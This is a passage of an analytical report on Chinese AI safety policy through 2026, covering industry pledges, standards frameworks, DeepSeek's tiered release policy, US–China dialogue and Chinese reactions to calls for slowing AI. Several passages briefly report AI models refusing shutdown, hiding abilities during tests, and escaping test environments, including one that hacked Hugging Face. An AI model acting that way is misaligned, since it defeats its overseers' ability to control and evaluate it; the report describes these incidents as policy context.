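The Chinese state was more involved in these commitments than a government would normally be in a Western industry pledge. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) organised them under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, which belongs to the ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat, and the head of CAICT is also the alliance's secretary-general. Early in 2025, CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March to send it details of their safety teams and test data. Concordia AI took this as a sign of serious intent, although the pledges contain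 no penalties.

Singer argued that AIIA's involvement had foreshadowed regulation before. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge, which he considered the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that pattern held, the 2024 pledges might be an early draft of rules on frontier AI.

This is a single precedent, and the CAC, rather than the ministry behind the earlier pledge, wrote the rules that followed. The CAC had strong reasons of its own. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that personalised feeds could push aside officially approved news, while deepfakes could make fabrications look authentic. The precedent therefore suggests that an industry pledge can supply ideas to a powerful regulator that already wants to act, but it is much weaker evidence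 that a pledge can make a regulator want to act. The earlier process also took two to three years. On that schedule, rules based on the 2024 pledges would be due around 2027, so it is too early to call Singer wrong.

In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), a critique of the convergence argument, Colville points out that ten of the pledges' seventeen signatories contributed to the CAC's March 2025 standards. He concludes that the pledges probably use "safety" in the same sense as those standards, with political security first.

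This is a large inference to draw from a list of contributors. The pledges came from a different part of the state and do not mention political content, and a company has good reason to help write standards it must obey, whatever it thinks of catastrophic risk. But Colville's comparison shows how much more demanding the content rules are than the pledges. The standards require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month, and nothing in the pledges is nearly as specific.

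### Why redlines were unattractive

Singer attributed the missing redlines mainly to economic concerns. The government wanted to show that it was embracing AI and worried about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Redlines could have looked like a return to overregulation.

In their July 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan place this explanation in a longer history. They argue that China's leaders use technology to promote growth when they feel behind, and reassert control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. Then Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. The leadership felt able to fine and restrict its technology companies, and the CAC wrote its first AI rules.

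The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, at a time when economic growth was falling to about 3 per cent. The CAC's first draft of rules for generative AI, in April 2023, would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final rules that July were milder. The NDRC was the second signatory to the final rules, a sign that economic planners were gaining influence.

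The companies made their safety pledges at the end of this catch-up period. A redline commits a company to halt under certain conditions, and officials trying to revive investment had little reason to promote one. This history fits Singer's explanation well, although it is better evidence of the government's motives than of the companies'.

Singer and Sheehan's account is less useful for predicting future policy. DeepSeek's success restored the leaders' confidence in Chinese AI, but the wider economy remained weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that this combination makes policy harder to anticipate. In the earlier periods they describe, the two pressures pushed policy in the same direction, so it is impossible to tell from those periods which one is stronger.

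The cycle is also hard to apply to frontier safety because "control" in this history mostly means control of information and of companies. In 2025, for example, provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees surrendered their passports. The Party could greatly tighten that sort of control without requiring companies to test their models for biological weapons risks.

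### The standards roadmap

Standards were another way to turn general concern into specific duties. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which they called a roadmap for standards. TC260 (the cybersecurity standards committee) and China's computer emergency response centre released it under the CAC's guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) dates the release to 15 September 2025. Laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework.

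The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and political content is still prominent among them. Sheehan and Singer were more interested in what the drafters had added or expanded since the first version a year earlier. This included material on open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and alter. The drafters warned that a flaw in such a model could spread to every product built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only remedy they proposed was for developers to assess these flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

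The drafters were more concrete about weapons, warning that terrorists might obtain nuclear, biological or chemical knowledge through AI systems that look up information before answering. They proposed keeping such sensitive material out of training data. To prevent loss of control, they wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. They also proposed grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for the grading.

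The 2024 version of the framework already warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0, released in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. These additions support Sheehan and Singer's claim of growing concern, but they look more like the development of an existing worry than a change of mind.

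They also considered whether the framework was meant for foreigners. It came with an official English translation and referred to Xi's global initiative. But the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings that followed, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. They concluded that its main audience was domestic, which makes it better evidence of Chinese thinking than the declarations China signs at summits.

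The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compared it to voluntary risk guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, but expected China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. As evidence, they noted that TC260 had drafted a plan of standards within four months of the first framework, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had since taken effect.

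The example offers only limited encouragement for frontier safety, because the quick success was in labelling content, where the CAC already had rules and experience. According to Concordia AI, TC260's plan covered 24 existing and future standards. Some on AI-assisted cyberattacks were approved or in development, but those on loss of control and on aligning models with human intentions were still only planned.

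Official language became more urgent in 2026. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released that September, warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that its progress might outrun human prediction and control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of test environments into real systems. It calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk but still puts promoting innovation first.

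As of early December 2026, Chinese developers still did not seem to be required to test for such risks. Sheehan had named rules of this kind in 2024 as a sign to look for. At the end of that year, Concordia AI described the compulsory filing process as a check on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had only started building a state-led safety benchmark, which would address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to the Straits Times. In August, a foreign ministry official said China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

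### What companies have published

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due by February 2025. That October, the three researchers behind the CnAISDA study wrote in AI Frontiers that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though they called compliance patchy elsewhere too. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese pledges, which CnAISDA had released in July.

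DeepSeek's absence from CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) may mean little, because the document lists no companies and names only CnAISDA's own members as initiators. CAICT said it would work with the existing signatories on disclosure and testing.

The new version of the pledges adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent misuse of AI in high-risk situations, so it gives frontier risks a little more emphasis, as the three authors observed. But it drops the earlier promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the original pledges came to mentioning loss of control.

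The broadest measure of disclosure is a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and that only nine of those models had results available at or before launch. Seven of the nine developers had signed the 2024 pledges.

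The count includes several years before the pledges, and it covers no American companies for comparison. Developers may also have tested models privately, since the pledges required testing before release but didn't clearly require them to publish the results. The figures mean that outsiders usually can't check whether the companies kept their pledges, but they don't prove that the companies broke them. Foreign testers have found some problems. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

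DeepSeek went much further on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks it covers as cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek has also adopted redlines. It places each unreleased model in one of three tiers:

- L1 models are less capable in the relevant field than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
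- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model, but not the best models that companies keep under their own control. They need an analysis against the redlines, measures to reduce the risks, and approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the best models of any kind. Besides the committee's approval, they need evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the redlines and a written internal record.

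DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that when DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it will test the model without the protective filters used on its website and service. This is a sensible precaution, since people who download the weights do not get those filters.

DeepSeek never joined the Seoul Commitments, but this policy comes closer to their central requirement than anything in the Chinese pledges. It also suggests that redlines had become more acceptable to a leading Chinese company than Singer's account of early 2025 implies.

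A weakness of the tiers is that they compare a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed level of danger, so DeepSeek can release a very capable model without the committee's approval once someone else has released a stronger open one. The company could reply that a weaker model adds little to the existing danger, but that argument depends on the other developer's decision having been sound. The committee's seven or more members come from DeepSeek's own departments, and outside experts are invited only when necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

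## US–China talks and the Chinese response to calls for a slowdown, 2026

In May 2026, the day before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that their governments should try again at AI talks, which had made no progress two years earlier.

The first round of talks took place in Geneva in 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. By Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. He thought a better conversation was possible in 2026 because China had begun to invest more in safety. He cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose tests for extreme risks had given results that Jack Clark of Anthropic described as similar to his own company's.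 The danger was also more immediate, because new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon.

The Shanghai tests are good evidence of concern among Chinese scientists, but the Shanghai laboratory does not choose China's delegates, and Beijing sent people with a different agenda to Geneva. Singer's argument depended on officials having come to share the scientists' concern, a claim he did not fully support.

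Singer wanted a narrow agenda, starting with how to test models. Cars are crash-tested before sale, but AI tests were immature and mostly unstandardised, and a model can change after its release. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, while withholding the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that might increase the risk. He also wanted American developers to advise their government on what it could safely share, although he noted that developers have their own interests. He ruled out any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

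The Beijing summit produced an agreement to open a governmental dialogue on AI. Chinese and American sources describe the agreement in the same way, which leaves little doubt about it. Xiao and colleagues, at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua University, wrote in June that the two leaders had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to the dialogue.

### AI safety in parallel

In July, Sheehan (2026) set out a possible purpose for the dialogue in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He still thought binding agreements with real force were probably out of reach. Instead, under what he called "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the most important decisions would be domestic.

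Talks would still serve two purposes. One is to make both countries' systems safer by exchanging warnings of new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or deliberately escaping an operator's control. Governments could do some of this themselves and leave less sensitive subjects to Track 2 dialogues. The other is to let each government know what safety measures the other takes. Otherwise, Sheehan argued, leaders will assume their rival is racing ahead without any and feel pressure to do the same.

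He expected the two countries to learn from each other. American researchers had more experience of frontier safety, but Chinese regulators had spent four years building a system of compulsory registration, testing and technical standards without, in his view, greatly slowing innovation. He thought the United States could learn from how that system worked, though he did not want it to copy a system designed partly to control speech.

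Sharing safety methods is risky because they can also help a rival build better AI. To test whether a model can design a pathogen, for instance, researchers must work out what a successful design would look like, and a developer could train a model towards that goal. Sheehan accepted that safety and capability are sometimes hard to separate, and proposed judging each exchange by how much it would improve one relative to the other. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he wrote, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. If direct technical exchange was too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

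The percentages are hypothetical, and there is no accepted scale of safety for calculating them. They also don't account for a problem with open models, which is that people who download one can often remove its safeguards but keep any extra capability that came with them. A trade that looks excellent for a model available only through a company's website could therefore be a poor one if the public can download the same model.

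In 2024 Sheehan had compared such exchanges to the sharing of nuclear safety devices during the Cold War. Both sides gain when a country gives its enemy a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a bomb, because the lock makes an accidental explosion less likely without making the bomb more destructive. The most useful exchanges in AI are harder to separate from dangerous capabilities. General procedures for supervising a model or reporting an incident resemble the lock fairly well, but detailed tests for biological capabilities do not.

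Another objection is that neither government can check what the other tells it. Sheehan replied that the talks do not require trust. He said American officials should not simply believe Chinese officials' claims that they take a risk very seriously and test for it, but that a long discussion often makes it obvious whether people have thought hard about a problem and worked on it. Combined with an analysis of China's interests, what they learned would help American officials predict what China might do.

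That is a reasonable description of what experts can learn from talking to each other, but a less convincing guide to what a state will do. In either country, someone who cares more about growth may overrule an official who understands the danger perfectly, and the government could send well-informed delegates who have few safeguards to describe.

Sheehan was firmest about chips. He thought safety work done as a grudging concession would fail, because the problem keeps changing and needs sustained effort. He also thought the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to bargain. The proposal therefore asks little of Beijing and also excludes the main thing Beijing had asked for in Geneva.

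The approach suits risks that a country would want to reduce even if others did not. China has good reason to stop its own models from helping terrorists, whatever the United States does. The approach is harder to apply to a slowdown, because a country that slows down alone may lose its position. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears from people concerned with AI safety, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Self-interest would lead both countries to slow down only if each government were persuaded that going too fast is dangerous for itself. Sheehan conceded that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

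### The reaction to Amodei's essay

Seven weeks later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. In November, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang examined the Chinese response in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). They concluded that the official reaction was hostile, while much of the technical and policy community was sceptical of pacing but had not rejected it outright.

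Two days after the essay appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". *China Daily*, which the state publishes for foreign readers, objected to the American view of AI as a contest that only one country can win.

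Sheehan and Zhuang argue that these attacks were mostly about how the essay treated China and only slightly about pacing. Amodei had written that America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that the Party will respond to criticism of itself when a technology policy proposal includes it.

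The timing supports them. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government did not respond. The *Global Times* had also published a calm, factual report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Another Chinese outlet carried the report on 10 September, and Cowhig (2026) translated it in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The hostility came only after Amodei's essay, which combined pacing with containment. But the essay was also more prominent than the earlier statements, which may explain part of the difference.

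Even hostile coverage left some room for cooperation. In the *Global Times*, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported Chinese experts' criticism of Washington's race mentality but also their view that no winner could escape the risks of AI. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought both American camps, for and against slowing down, wanted to contain China, a suspicion that a better argument about safety will not remove.

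Beijing's coolness may also have a cause that has little to do with containment. In a Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that China's leaders worry more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI acting on its own. If she is right, they would have little enthusiasm for pacing even if the proposal did not mention export controls.

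Sheehan and Zhuang found that, outside the state media, much of the technology and business coverage was factual. Journalists tracked which American executives supported pacing and described the different camps. In the wider discussion, many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Those who suspect a plot to hold China back might reconsider if Americans made the same proposal without new export controls. Those who think a slowdown is unworkable would want to know how anybody could verify it. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) also took doubts about feasibility seriously in the American debate, and Singer described the science of verification as nascent.

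In the November study, Sheehan and Zhuang write that some influential members of China's AI policy community had told them in conversation that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. This is the study's most interesting claim and also the hardest to assess.

Anonymity is understandable, since a Chinese adviser who publicly supported pacing would be contradicting the foreign ministry, and people may well be franker in private. But those who talk to Carnegie are probably more international and more concerned about safety than their colleagues, and they may emphasise what an American visitor hopes to hear. The conversations show interest in pacing among people with some influence, but not how common it is or whether anyone has pressed the idea on the leadership. Sheehan and Zhuang do not claim much more than this, and say that the wider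 community is "in no way embracing pacing".

Public statements by named people provide a little evidence. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, the 人民日报 (2026) (*People's Daily*) printed an interview in which Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush for quick success. The English version appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Zeng has held such views for years, so his statements are not evidence of a recent change, but the Party's main newspaper was willing to print an argument for going more slowly.

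Chinese media could still discuss the subject after the ministry's reaction. In October the Shanghai news site The Paper published a long interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a foreign expert on AI governance who was attending a forum in Xiong'an. In 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he said that the race had to slow down, which required China and the United States to agree on what nobody should do.

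Others have come much closer to rejecting a slowdown. On 2 December, two weeks after the study appeared, Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder AI because of "one concern or another". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, relays the remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao's 2021 paper on catastrophic risk was Sheehan's first example of changing Chinese views, and Gao now sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He had not dismissed safety, since he wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. But his case shows that a scientist can write about catastrophic risk and still oppose slowing down, and he is more senior than most of those on the other side.

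"Sceptical" therefore seems a fair description of the community as a whole, if the word also covers some people who simply reject pacing. Three days after Amodei's essay, Singer suggested in his exchange with Leicht that Beijing's position might change as Chinese companies saw more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That remains possible, but by early December no official had publicly endorsed a slowdown.

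### The Qiushi article

On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about Chinese reactions (jacquesthibs, 2026).

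A comparison with earlier documents supports his view. The Third Plenum decision included a promise to supervise AI but did not mention loss of control, and the Politburo summary of April 2025 referred only to unprecedented risks. Chinese standards had described self-improving systems in more detail, but a technical committee wrote them. Officials across China read *Qiushi* to learn how the Party thinks. Because its audience is mainly domestic, the warning was probably not written to please foreigners.

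The more cautious reading is that the article expresses the journal's own view and does not announce a change of policy. The article does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean rapid progress rather than a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself. Under either translation, the article clearly describes a threat to human survival.

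Two other *Qiushi* pieces make the cautious reading more plausible. One is *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), published on the journal's website in July after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face. Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, called for faster governance alongside continued AI development, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led policy. The journal had therefore already taken loss of control seriously while supporting development.

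On the same day as the November warning, *Qiushi* published a very different essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping. *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (2026) argues that AI is a machine made by humans and not a new species, that it shows no clear sign of consciousness, and that it cannot make revolutionary discoveries like Einstein's. *Qiushi* printed both pieces, so it has not settled on a single doctrine about superintelligence. The warning is best understood as permission for officials and scholars to discuss human extinction as a serious possibility, not as an instruction to act on it. That permission matters because people in the Chinese system watch such journals to learn what is acceptable.

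### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

Xi's visit to Washington in late September gave the two governments a chance to put their May agreement into practice, but neither agreed to a slowdown. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), they would create a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The word "next" implies that officials had already met.

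The incident channel is the less certain of the two, although the White House announced it as a shared mechanism. In another Carnegie commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) notes that the hotline might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier phoning each other in a crisis. Prescott also cites reporting by *WIRED* that Trump had not approved a more formal version and that China had been noncommittal.

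Xi's own public remarks were more general. According to Lee, he called on the two countries to work together to prevent misuse of AI and repeated his position, held since 2023, that AI must stay under human control. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Lee places this statement before the talks, while Prescott places it after them. If Lee is right, Trump can't have been reporting what Xi told him at the summit.

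Prescott wrote that the leaders had done little of consequence. He added that Trump had gathered the heads of AI companies for a state dinner in the same week that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment. If a more harmful incident occurred before governments acted, he wrote, people would remember the summit as a "fatal blunder".

Opening a dialogue was roughly what Sheehan had asked for, and he had treated binding agreements as a bonus, so the absence of one was not a failure by his standard. Trump's attitude at home is more damaging to Sheehan's proposal. Two days before the state dinner, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and compared concerns about its safety to hoaxes. AI safety in parallel relies on each government reducing risks out of self-interest, and Trump was saying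 that he saw little need to. Prescott thought that even a parallel understanding could reduce the risk, but that Trump did not want one.

Trump took a different tone two months later, after meeting Xi again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs compared these statements with China's record of the meeting, which is short and adds little detail.

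The American statements may be accurate. An agreement about military decisions would fit Xi's position on human control. But "guardrails" could mean anything from shared tests to a general promise of responsible behaviour, and the Chinese record doesn't help establish which was meant. Chinese accounts clearly support only one of the year's announced results, the dialogue itself. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Miailhe had told 澎湃新闻 that the two countries could use that meeting and a second summit in Florida at the end of the year to go further, starting with ways to detect and respond to AI incidents.
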